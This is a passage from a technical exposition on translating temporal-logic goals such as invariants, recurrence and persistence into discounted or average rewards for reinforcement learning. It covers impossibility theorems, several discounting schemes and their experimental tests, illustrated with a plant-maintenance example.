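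$$V_1 \ge G_{\text{run}} - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t\,p = G_{\text{run}} - \frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Action 2 leads to the damaged run with probability 1 − η. With probability η it leads to the safe run instead, whose return can be higher by at most 1/(1 − γ). Its value V₂ satisfies

$$V_2 \le G_{\text{dmg}} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Together these give

$$V_1 - V_2 \;\ge\; \Delta - \frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

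Since γ and Δ are fixed, we can choose positive p and η small enough to make the right-hand side positive. Every reward-optimal policy then still chooses action 1. But the plant now breaks with probability 1 under action 1, whereas action 2 satisfies G ¬*dmg* with probability η. So no reward-optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works because the discounted value changes continuously with p and η, while the satisfaction probability of action 1 jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as p is above 0. (A limit average can jump in the same way, which is one reason to consider averaging instead of discounting.)

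The example also shows that the formula can give a strange ranking. With a reward of 1 per intact minute, γ = 0.99, p = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the expected discounted return is about 91 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. Action 1 keeps the plant running normally for about 1,000 minutes on average, while action 2 destroys it at once in 99 cases out of 100. Many operators would prefer the discounted reward's ranking to the formula's here.

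The loss in this proof is small, since choosing action 1 gives up a satisfaction probability of only η, but overhaul and drift give a much bigger loss. Suppose the environment is the same, except that action 2 fails with probability 0.05 and leads to *safe* with probability 0.95. If p = 0, action 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1 and action 2 with probability 0.95, so the reward must make action 1 strictly better. Because the value of action 1 changes continuously with p, action 1 remains better for some small positive p. At that p, the reward-optimal policy has satisfaction probability 0, although 0.95 is available. The same is true of every discounted reward that handles p = 0 correctly, though the value of p may differ.

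The original proof for reachability uses a choice between a fast but uncertain route and a slow but certain one. The fast route reaches the goal at the first step with probability slightly below 1, and otherwise never reaches it. The slow route leads to a waiting state, which has a small probability of moving to the goal at each step. The slow route is optimal because it reaches the goal with probability 1. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that with a reward of 1 on arrival, a run that first reaches its target at step k is worth γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a fast route that succeeds 95% of the time is worth about 0.94, while a slow route with a 0.001 chance per step of leaving the waiting state is worth about 0.09. They also report that the impossibility extends to translations that preserve only near-optimality.

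The invariant proof also applies to the plant's temperature goals. If a permanently cold state replaces *damaged*, and the temperature is in the band in every other state, then a run satisfies GF *band*, FG *band* and the five-minute repair deadline exactly when it never enters the cold state. Each goal therefore has the same satisfaction probabilities as the invariant, so no translation of any of them into discounted rewards preserves optimality.

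### What remains possible

The theorem concerns a translator that doesn't know the transition probabilities. If the designer knows that p = 0.001, any γ of 0.982 or more ranks overhaul above drift. If the designer knows only that p is either 0 or at least 0.0001, γ = 0.9982 still works, because the discounted returns correctly rank drift higher when p = 0 and overhaul higher otherwise. Several methods use this fact to guarantee a correct result once a parameter is close enough to 1, although how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

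A designer with complete knowledge can always construct a discounted reward that works, though it may be useless. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a suitable reward can make any given deterministic positional policy optimal. For an LTL goal, the product of the environment and a suitable automaton has an optimal policy of this kind. The designer could compute that policy and give a reward of 1 whenever the controller takes the action it prescribes. This reward would correct the choice between the rig and the routine, whereas a reward per inspection leads to the wrong choice for every γ above about 0.5. But a designer who can compute the policy doesn't need a learner to find it.

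The theorem also doesn't apply to goals with a fixed horizon. To express "no damage in the first 1,000 minutes", a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at minute 1,000 if the plant is still intact. The expected return is then γ^1000 times the satisfaction probability, so it ranks policies correctly whatever P is. At γ = 0.9 that factor is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so in practice the designer would choose a γ much closer to 1 or a much larger reward. The five-minute repair deadline isn't a fixed-horizon goal, because it has to be met again and again without end.

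### Markov rewards and known environments

A reward without memory cannot express some tasks, even when the designer knows all the transition probabilities. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of finite runs. For each definition, they find an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express in that environment.

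In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. In the plant, the states could be alternating day and night shifts, and the actions could be inspecting sensor A and inspecting sensor B. The operator accepts inspecting A by day and B by night, or the reverse, but not inspecting the same sensor on both shifts.

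Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. An optimal policy takes only optimal actions in the states it visits. One policy inspects A by day and the other inspects B, so both actions are optimal by day, and the same holds by night. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so inspecting A on both shifts is optimal too. No Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues also show that for some tasks no Markov reward works even if the designer can choose γ as well.

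This failure has a different cause from the one in the theorem of Alur and colleagues. The shift task fails because the reward must be computed from each inspection separately, even though the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves. In overhaul and drift, the reward can depend on the full history, but it fails because the same reward must work for every p.

Using several reward signals together can replace some of the missing memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional Markov reward. For the shifts, the designer could count inspections of A and B in separate discounted sums and require each sum to be at least γ/(1 − γ²). Both acceptable policies meet this requirement, but a policy that always inspects the same sensor fails because one of its sums is zero.

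Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a known finite environment, or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the discounted number of times each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for neighbouring policies, which differ from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's return is a linear function of the rewards, so linear programming can look for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and every neighbouring policy a lower one. They tested this on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. A set of acceptable policies was harder to express when the policies in it differed more from one another.

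The same approach works for any finite list of environments with the same states and actions, provided a common reward exists. Overhaul and drift show that it can work for such a list but still fail in general. Suppose γ = 0.9, p is either 0 or 0.001, and the reward is 1 for each intact minute after an overhaul but 0.951 for each intact minute under drift. At p = 0, the discounted return is 9.51 for drift and 9.5 for overhaul. At p = 0.001, drift's return falls to about 9.43, so overhaul is better. Both rankings are correct, even though γ is far below the 0.981 that the uniform reward needs.

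This reward works for every p above about 0.00012 but fails for smaller positive values. Setting the reward for drift even closer to 0.95 lowers this limit, but never to 0. Abel and colleagues prove that, even for a finite list of environments, a task can have a suitable reward in each one but no single reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate define a task as a complete ranking of all policies. Training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so they require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too. They prove limits on what rewards can express for three kinds of task.

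Their first result is that when policies are ranked using several Markov rewards, one for each objective, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. An operator might want to keep the discounted damage score above a fixed level and, subject to that, hold the temperature as well as possible. Except in trivial cases, no weighted sum ranks policies this way, because a large enough improvement in temperature control can always compensate for a given loss in safety.

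Skalse and Abate also consider attitudes to risk. A policy that earns 11 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of 5.5, so it scores higher than a policy that reliably earns 5. A cautious operator might still prefer the reliable one. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility function that has diminishing returns. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reproduce the effect of such a function when γ is at least 0.5, because if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

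So a designer can't make the rig less attractive by adding diminishing returns while still ranking runs by inspections. A suitable reward can exist in an environment where many of those runs are impossible, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. This result doesn't apply to a reward machine, because it can record that the controller has already inspected the sensor and give a smaller reward the next time. If it rewarded only the first inspection, the routine would earn more than the rig, but the controller would have no incentive to inspect again.

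The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is an agent that should always be able to return to its start state, whether or not it actually returns. For each known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, because the designer can work out in advance which states allow a return. No single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transition probabilities.

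LTL can't express such requirements directly either, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. This matters for maintenance goals because k-maintainability requires the ability to recover within k undisturbed steps. A run that never leaves the band satisfies G *band* even if the heater is broken and the plant could not have recovered from a disturbance. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal tasks may be safer for an agent that trains in a simulator, because an agent that avoids states close to danger has some protection if the simulator underestimates the risks.

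LTL and discounted rewards can each express some preferences that the other can't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It finds that LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't. As an example of what LTL can't express, suppose nothing in the plant is random, and three fixed policies cause damage after a day, after a year and never. Any LTL formula is either true or false of each run, so it sorts the three policies into at most two grades. A reward of 1 per intact minute ranks all three in the order an operator would choose, at every discount factor.

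## Discounted schemes that are correct in the limit

Counting visits to accepting states fails because frequent visits can make up for a risk that the visits stop. One repair is to make each visit worth a little less than the one before, so that the total approaches 1 but never exceeds it. If a run visits accepting states N times, its score is

$$1-\zeta^{N},$$

where ζ is a number slightly below 1. A run that keeps visiting forever scores exactly 1, however long the gaps between its visits. Under GF *check*, the rig that inspects every minute with probability 0.5, and otherwise never, has an expected score of 0.5. The routine that inspects every 100 minutes without fail scores 1. These are the satisfaction probabilities, and they come out right for every ζ between 0 and 1.

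The remaining error comes from runs that visit for a while and then stop. Such a run violates the recurrence condition and should score 0, but it scores 1 − ζ^N, which is close to 0 only if ζ is close enough to 1. Three schemes published between 2018 and 2023 use slightly different forms of this idea.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) made an earlier attempt, without a cap, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They joined the environment to a deterministic Rabin automaton and derived the reward from its acceptance condition. They claimed to prove that the method finds a policy with satisfaction probability 1 whenever one exists. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* restates their rule, in which the designer picks one Rabin pair (A, R), gives a positive reward for each visit to A, imposes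 a much larger penalty for each visit to R, and uses an ordinary discount factor close to 1. The paper then gives two counterexamples to the 2014 claim.

One of them is a grid with four cells: a start cell, two good cells next to it, and a bad cell in the opposite corner. At each step the agent rests or moves. A move from the start leads to each good cell with probability 1/2, and a move from a good cell leads to the start or the bad cell with probability 1/2 each. (The original example allows any probability p.) The agent has to settle in a good cell forever and never enter the bad one. It is certain to succeed if it moves once and then rests forever.

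The automaton, however, has a separate Rabin pair for each good cell, and the reward uses only one of the pairs. An agent that lands in the cell without a reward therefore leaves it and risks the bad cell. Its probability x of eventually settling in the rewarded cell satisfies

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,x,$$

so x = 2/3. The reward-optimal policy satisfies the formula with probability 2/3, although 1 is available.

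The other counterexample has a single pair and no penalties. As with the reward per inspection, the scheme fails because a risky action leads to more frequent visits than a safe one. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata remove the need to choose a pair, but the problem remains. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that a 2019 method combining such an automaton with a constant reward and a constant discount factor was also incorrect.

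Oura and colleagues also use an ordinary discount factor, and prove that their method can learn an optimal policy when this factor is close enough to 1. But they count a policy as satisfying a formula if it does so with any probability above 0, so the rig and the routine both qualify.

### A success sink

The repair in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* adds one state, a success sink, to the product MDP. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent's only objective is to reach the sink. In a simulator, the trainer can implement this by ending the episode with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition and giving a reward of 1 only when the episode ends this way.

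A run that would make N accepting visits reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ^N, which is the score given above. A policy that makes 100 accepting visits and then no more counts as successful with probability 63% at ζ = 0.99, but only 1% at ζ = 0.9999.

The proof that a large enough ζ works is short. Under a fixed positional policy, a run in a finite product eventually settles into a set of states that it visits again and again. Let a be the policy's satisfaction probability, and let f be the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles. A run that fails can reach the sink only through one of those early visits, each of which leads there with probability 1 − ζ. Therefore

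$$a \;\le\; \Pr(\text{reach the sink}) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best positional policies and the next best, and let f_max be the largest f of any positional policy. If (1 − ζ) f_max is below δ, no inferior policy can rank above the best one. With f_max = 100 and δ = 0.05, any ζ above 0.9995 meets this condition.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. A policy reaches the sink with probability 1 only if it satisfies the formula with probability 1, so a policy that might fail always scores less than 1. Counting visits does not provide this guarantee.

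The drawback is that rewards arrive late. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent needs 10,000 accepting visits on average to reach the sink. With one inspection every 100 minutes, the routine would take a million minutes, or about 1.9 years of simulated time, to earn its first reward.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, give the reward earlier. The agent earns 1 at every accepting transition, and the run still ends there with probability 1 − ζ. Because this probability is the same at every accepting transition, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent is rewarded from its first accepting transition.

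The random ending isn't needed either. The agent collects the reward for its i-th visit only if the run has survived the i − 1 visits before it, which has probability ζ^(i−1). The designer can let the run continue and pay these amounts directly:

$$1+\zeta+\zeta^2+\dots+\zeta^{N-1}=\frac{1-\zeta^N}{1-\zeta}.$$

This is a discounted return in which the discount applies only when the agent has just earned something.

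### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also discounts the time between visits, but much more weakly. In an accepting state the agent earns 1 − γ₁ and the discount factor is γ₁. In every other state it earns nothing and the discount factor is γ₂, which is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, a run with N visits would score 1 − γ₁^N, as in the sink scheme.

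Suppose a run starts at an accepting visit and makes another every k steps. Its return V satisfies V = 1 − γ₁ + γ₁γ₂^(k−1) V, because the same situation recurs after one discount by γ₁ and k − 1 discounts by γ₂. Hence

$$V=\frac{1-\gamma_1}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2^{\,k-1}}.$$

The correct value is 1 for every k. The table compares the formula's results with the return of a run that makes 100 visits in consecutive minutes and then stops, for which the correct value is 0.

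| γ₁ | γ₂ | 100 visits, then none | A visit every 10 minutes | A visit every 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.634 | 0.918 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.634 | 0.999 | 0.910 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.010 | 0.917 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | 0.010 | 0.999 | 0.909 |

Runs that stop making visits score too much if γ₁ is too low, and runs with rare visits score too little if γ₂ is too low. Raising γ₁ alone fixes the first error but makes the second worse, as the middle rows show, because each visit then earns less while the loss between visits stays the same.

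Bozkurt and colleagues therefore let both factors approach 1 at different speeds, with the condition

$$\frac{1-\gamma_2}{1-\gamma_1}\to 0.$$

They prove that every policy's value then approaches its satisfaction probability. Setting 1 − γ₁ to the square root of 1 − γ₂ meets the condition, as in the table's first row. If the two factors were equal, V would approach 1/k instead of 1, and the agent would again maximise the frequency of visits.

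The ranking can still be wrong for any particular pair of factors. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, the rig scores 0.5 and the routine 0.506. If the routine could inspect only every 1,000 minutes, its score would drop to 0.096, and the agent would choose the rig. Raising γ₂ to 0.999999 would restore the correct order.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) set the discount factor to exactly 1 outside accepting states and call the result eventual discounting. Each visit to an accepting state earns the agent a reward of 1 and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. This is the discounted form of the sink scheme that Hahn and colleagues derived, with the parameter renamed.

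Voloshin and colleagues add a bound on what the agent can lose at a given γ. Let O_π be the expected number of accepting visits under a policy π in those runs that violate the formula. If π* maximises the satisfaction probability and π_γ maximises the eventually discounted return, then

$$\Pr(\pi^*\models\varphi)-\Pr(\pi_\gamma\models\varphi)\;\le\;2\ln\!\left(\tfrac1\gamma\right)\sup_\pi O_\pi.$$

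If no policy makes more than 100 visits on average before failing, the loss at γ = 0.9999 is at most 0.02. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 2.01, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

The bound also gives no guarantee if O_π has no upper limit. Suppose the controller can set the wear on a valve to any positive level, and the plant stays intact for 1/p minutes on average at wear level p. By choosing a small enough p, the controller can make this average arbitrarily large. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers work with finite precision, so the number of policies is finite and O_π has a maximum. That maximum may still be enormous. If the smallest available p is one in a billion, guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 requires a γ within about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

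### Safe parameters depend on unknown probabilities

Limit theorems for all three schemes show that, for each finite environment, parameters close enough to 1 make the reward-optimal policy maximise the satisfaction probability. How close they must be depends on the environment. The sink scheme's threshold uses f_max and δ, which both depend on the transition probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues' proof requires every policy's value to differ from its satisfaction probability by at most half the smallest gap between two different satisfaction probabilities. The eventual-discounting bound does not include this gap but still contains O_π.

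This is expected from the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, and it is clearest for invariants. For G ¬*dmg*, the automaton is in an accepting state in every minute before damage, so every intact minute counts as a visit. Since there are no gaps between visits for the schemes to treat differently, all three reduce to the ordinary discounted reward of 1 per intact minute, up to a constant factor. In the choice between overhaul and drift, where drift damages the plant with probability p per minute, the agent therefore still needs a ζ above 1/(1 + 19p) to choose the overhaul. The schemes correct the treatment of rare visits, which matters for recurrence conditions, but they do not correct an agent's preference for certain damage later over a small risk of damage now.

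The general proof can also require a larger ζ than necessary. With p = 0.001, the drifting plant makes 1,000 accepting visits on average before it breaks, and the two satisfaction probabilities differ by 0.95. The sink scheme's proof then guarantees the right choice only for ζ above 0.99905, although 0.982 would be enough.

Fixing the parameters makes the learning problem easier to analyse. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* proves that, with high probability, a learner can get close to the best possible value of Bozkurt and colleagues' objective after a number of samples that can be computed in advance. That guarantee applies to the discounted return for the chosen γ₁ and γ₂, so if γ₂ is too low for the plant, the learner will reliably find the wrong policy.

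### A discount factor of exactly 1

Setting γ₂ to 1 looks attractive, because it removes the penalty for rare visits and leaves one parameter instead of two. The difficulty lies in how learning algorithms estimate values. Most of them use the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the state that follows. For a fixed policy and the two discount factors, it reads

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma_1+\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting},\\ \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

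where s′ is the next state. Q-learning repeatedly adjusts its estimates until they approximately satisfy an equation of this kind, with the best action in place of a fixed policy. If the equation has several solutions, the estimates can settle on a wrong one.

Xuan and colleagues show this with three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state that repeats forever, and the other leads to a non-accepting state that also repeats forever. In the plant, the accepting state could be endless inspection and the non-accepting one permanent damage. With γ₂ = 1 the equations are

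$$V(\text{inspecting})=1-\gamma_1+\gamma_1V(\text{inspecting}),\qquad V(\text{damaged})=V(\text{damaged}).$$

The left equation gives 1, while any number satisfies the right one. The true value of the damaged state is 0, since the agent never receives any reward there, but 2 also satisfies the equation, and an agent with that estimate would deliberately damage the plant.

Any γ₂ below 1 rules out the false solutions, because V = γ₂V holds only for V = 0. A wrong estimate may still take many updates to correct. At γ₂ = 0.9999, each update reduces the estimate for the damaged state by at most 0.01%, so an estimate that starts at 2 needs more than 6,900 updates to fall below 1.

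Xuan and colleagues also give a condition for keeping γ₂ = 1. Under a fixed policy, a set of states is a rejecting trap if a run that enters it can't leave, keeps visiting all its states, and never meets an accepting one. If the value is fixed at 0 in every rejecting trap, the true values are the only solution. A learner doesn't know in advance which states form traps, because that depends on the policy and on which transitions are possible.

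Starting every estimate at 0 solves the problem for a fixed policy, since nothing inside a trap can then raise its value. It isn't enough for Q-learning, which always copies the value of the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the controller can start the rig or wait, and waiting changes nothing. The true value of starting the rig is 0.5, but after some lucky trials its estimate may reach 0.8, and the next update for waiting copies this number. Later failures bring the estimate for starting back to 0.5. But with γ₂ = 1, the estimate for waiting depends only on the larger of the two estimates, which is now its own 0.8, so it never falls and the controller waits forever.

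Bozkurt and colleagues had raised a similar objection to the sink scheme in 2019, noting that undiscounted Q-learning can't lower any values if they all start at 1. Eventual discounting has γ₂ = 1 by definition, and Xuan and colleagues count it among several methods from 2021 to 2023 that allow this setting. Their results show that false solutions exist, but don't show that the published experiments ended up with one.

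An agent that has learned the correct values can still follow a bad policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a product with one state and two actions, only one of which gives an accepting visit. In the plant these could be "inspect" and "skip". Skipping once doesn't lower the value if the controller inspects afterwards, so both actions have the value 1, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of skipping never inspects. The paper's software, Mungojerrie, avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value. With γ₂ = 0.9999, skipping would be worth 0.9999 and there would be no tie.

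### The experiments from 2018 to 2023

The tests of these schemes used small simulated environments, and they are better evidence that the methods run as intended than that one scheme is better than another. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, including a traffic network taken from Sadigh and colleagues. For each model, a model checker with full access to the transition probabilities confirmed the satisfaction probability the learner found. The best probability was 1 in 19 of the models, the case in which every ζ is correct in theory, and 0.5 and 0.823 in the other two.

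One of the 21 models shows why ζ matters even in the easy case. The agent chooses between two chains of states, 41 states in all. Chain *a* has accepting transitions along its whole length but ends in a part without any, while chain *b* has none on the way but ends in an accepting component. Choosing *b* satisfies the objective with probability 1. In training runs of 20,000 episodes with 80 steps each, Q-learning did not learn to prefer *b* at low ζ, so the software mixed the two chains and satisfied the objective half the time. Above some value of ζ, the probability of satisfying it jumped to 1. The theorem still holds, since *b* is worth more than *a* at every ζ, but the difference can be too small to learn. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, chain *a* would score 0.999999, compared with 1 for *b*.

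Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on two grid worlds with γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, whose product had 80 states, it had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The learned policy avoided the shortest route, which carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. Most of the estimated probabilities were accurate, but there were visible errors in two cells where an episode's return was either 1 or 0.

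Their other task is closer to a maintenance goal. A robot in a nursery must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The learned policy followed the intended routine. Neither study compared its method with another learning method, so neither shows what the second discount factor contributes.

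Voloshin and colleagues used larger environments, some with continuous states and actions: a 10 × 10 grid, a small Pacman game, a plane with coloured zones, and a simplified driving simulator. The tasks included staying in a yellow zone forever (an FG condition) and driving round a circular track without crashing. They compared learning with and without their replay method, which reuses each recorded step for every automaton state, much as CRM does for reward machines. The method also adds every possible declaration, so a plant controller that passes through *warm* would learn from the same step what happens if it declares there. Replay sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator.

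Both sides of that comparison used eventual discounting, so the experiment does not test the discounting scheme. The results are learning curves and sample trajectories. Voloshin and colleagues point out that no general method is known for determining a policy's satisfaction probability when states and actions are continuous, so an agent that stays in the yellow zone throughout a plotted trajectory may still leave it later.

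*Mungojerrie* (2021) describes version 1.0 of the software used for the 21 models. It lets the user switch between several published reward schemes, and warns that one of them may produce suboptimal strategies.

All these experiments reset the environment after a limited number of steps, which lets the agent recover in the next episode from a wrong declaration or from damage. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) questions this reliance on episodes. It considers continuing tasks, which have no resets, and replaces the discounted return with the long-run average reward.

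## Average reward as the target of translation

The limit average gives a minute in the thirtieth year the same weight as the first minute, so unlike discounting, it doesn't favour late damage over early damage. This makes the translation exact for invariants. Suppose the machine gives 1 for every minute until damage and 0 from then on. A run then averages 1 if damage never occurs and 0 otherwise, so a policy's limit average is its probability of satisfying G ¬*dmg*. Alur and colleagues use this machine for safety goals. For F *b* they use the opposite rewards, 0 until *b* first holds and 1 afterwards.

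Overhauling the worn valve gives a limit average of 0.95. Letting it drift gives a limit average of 1 if the chance p of damage per minute is 0, and 0 for every p above 0. This jump cannot occur with a discounted reward or an average over a fixed window. Drift has the higher expected average over any window of up to 104 minutes when p = 0.001, and up to about 72 days when p is one in a million.

The same method works for any goal that an automaton can monitor with a rejecting sink. For the five-minute repair deadline, the machine gives a reward of 1 per minute until the temperature has been out of the band for six minutes in a row. Because these machines read only labels, the designer can use the same one in any plant.

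### Rare inspections earn too little

No finite record can refute GF *check*, so a reward machine should never permanently stop giving rewards. The obvious alternative is to give a reward of 1 for each inspection. The rig that has a 0.5 probability of inspecting every minute forever, and otherwise never inspects, then has an expected limit average of 0.5. The routine that inspects every 100 minutes has a limit average of only 0.01, even though it satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the rig does so with probability 0.5.

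A counter helps up to a point. If the machine gives 1 in every minute when there has been an inspection in the last 100 minutes, the routine earns 1 and the rig 0.5, as they should. But if the routine could inspect only once every 10,000 minutes, it would earn 0.01 again. Alur and colleagues prove that for every reward machine that reads only labels, there is an environment in which maximising the limit average doesn't maximise the probability of GF *check*.

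To prove this, we scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. We call a loop of machine states "busy" if the machine can follow it while every label contains *check*, and "silent" if the machine can follow it while no label does. For any busy loop and any silent loop, we can build an environment in which the controller's only choice is which of the two the machine ends up in. GF *check* holds in the busy loop and fails in the silent one, so the busy loop must have a higher average reward. The machine has only finitely many loops, so for some ε > 0, every busy loop's average is at least ε above every silent loop's.

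Next, take a part of the machine that it can't leave and in which it can get from every state to every other. If inspections stop while the machine is there, it must eventually repeat a state, so this part contains a silent loop. Let r be the loop's average reward, k its length and u a state on it. From u, a label with *check* may take the machine off the loop, but some sequence of further labels brings it back to u. Suppose this detour takes k′ steps in total. An environment can produce the silent loop m times, then the detour, and repeat this pattern forever. The inspections never stop, but the average reward is at most

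$$r + \frac{k'}{mk+k'}.$$

For a large enough m, the added term is below ε/2, so every busy loop earns at least ε/2 more than this pattern.

In a final example, the controller has two actions. Action 1 leads to a busy loop with probability q, and otherwise to a state where no inspection ever takes place. Action 2 always leads to the pattern of rare inspections. If q is below 1 but close enough to it, action 1 still yields a higher expected average reward. Maximizing the machine's average reward therefore leads the controller to satisfy the specification with probability q when it could do so with probability 1.

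The proof can be reversed for FG *band*. A plant that leaves the band less and less often, but never stops leaving it, can earn almost as much as one that stays in the band. The machine then gives it more reward than a plant that has a small probability of settling in the band for good and otherwise stays cold, although only the second plant has any chance of satisfying the formula.

Alur and colleagues consider a single machine that has to work in every environment. They leave open whether a designer could succeed by building a separate machine for each set of plant states and actions, still without knowing the transition probabilities.

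### Paying for commitment to a loop

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that a designer can translate ω-regular objectives into average rewards with reward machines. These machines read the plant's states and actions as well as the labels, and they need memory. In one of the paper's examples, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change the limit average, so a reward that depends only on the current step gives the same average to a car that visits once and then stays at home as to a car that never visits. Knowing all the transition probabilities doesn't remove this problem.

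A simple example of the construction is a plant with two states, *work* and *inspect*. In *work* the controller can stay or go to *inspect*, and from *inspect* it can only return. The goal is to visit *inspect* infinitely often. As with the skipped inspections earlier, a reward for merely being in an accepting end component wouldn't stop the controller from staying in *work* forever.

The machine instead selects an accepting end component with exactly one permitted action in each state. Here the permitted actions are going from *work* and returning from *inspect*. As long as the controller takes only permitted actions, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every minute spent in the component. If the controller ever takes another action there, the machine gives 0 from the next minute on.

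Alternating between *work* and *inspect* earns a limit average of 1. Following a loop of 100 states with a single inspection would earn the same, because the reward is for following the loop, not for inspecting. The theorem about labels does not rule out such a reward, because the machine reads the plant's state, which shows where in the loop the controller is. The machine can therefore treat 99 minutes without an inspection as progress.

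This version assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible. If the designer doesn't, the machine records every transition it has seen and looks for loops as if there were no others. It also keeps a flag. The flag goes off when the controller is in a known loop and takes a different action whose result the machine has seen before. Any new transition switches the flag back on, because it may change which loops exist. The machine gives 1 when the flag is on and the current state belongs to a known accepting loop. In the two-state plant, a run might begin like this:

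| Minute | State | Action | Seen before? | Reward | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *work* | stay | no | 0 | on |
| 1 | *work* | go | no | 0 | on |
| 2 | *inspect* | return | no | 0 | on |
| 3 | *work* | go | yes | 1 | on |
| 4 | *inspect* | return | yes | 1 | on |
| 5 | *work* | stay | yes | 1 | off |
| 6 | *work* | go | yes | 0 | off |

After minute 2 the machine has recorded the loop, and the rewards start. Staying in *work* at minute 5 switches the flag off. The plant has no unseen transitions left, so the flag never comes back on. The limit average is therefore 0, even if the controller inspects every other minute from then on.

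The machine thus gives some good policies too little, which is harmless as long as it never gives a policy too much and the best policies lose nothing. Write Avg(π) for the limit average of a policy π and Pr_π(φ) for its satisfaction probability. The paper's key lemma has two halves:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{for every } \pi: && \mathrm{Avg}(\pi)\le \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi),\\
&\text{for every } \pi \text{ there is a } \pi' \text{ with} && \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\le \mathrm{Avg}(\pi').
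\end{aligned}$$

For the upper line, every run has a limit average of either 0 or 1, and it gets 1 only if it ends up following some apparent loop forever. If that loop had an exit the machine hadn't seen, the run would eventually take it with probability 1, and the machine would stop treating the loop as closed. So the loop has no exit, and the run satisfies the formula. Rewards for loops that turn out to have an exit cover only finitely many minutes, which don't affect a limit average but would affect a discounted sum.

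For the lower line, let π′ copy π until it first reaches a state in a real accepting loop, and then follow the loop. Every accepting end component contains such a loop, because surplus actions can be deleted until each state has only one left. Almost every run of π that satisfies the formula therefore reaches a loop. Once π′ is following a loop, the machine eventually records all of the loop's transitions and gives a reward of 1 per minute from then on.

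Now suppose π maximises the limit average and σ is any other policy. Combining the two halves gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\sigma}(\varphi)\le \mathrm{Avg}(\sigma')\le \mathrm{Avg}(\pi)\le \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi),$$

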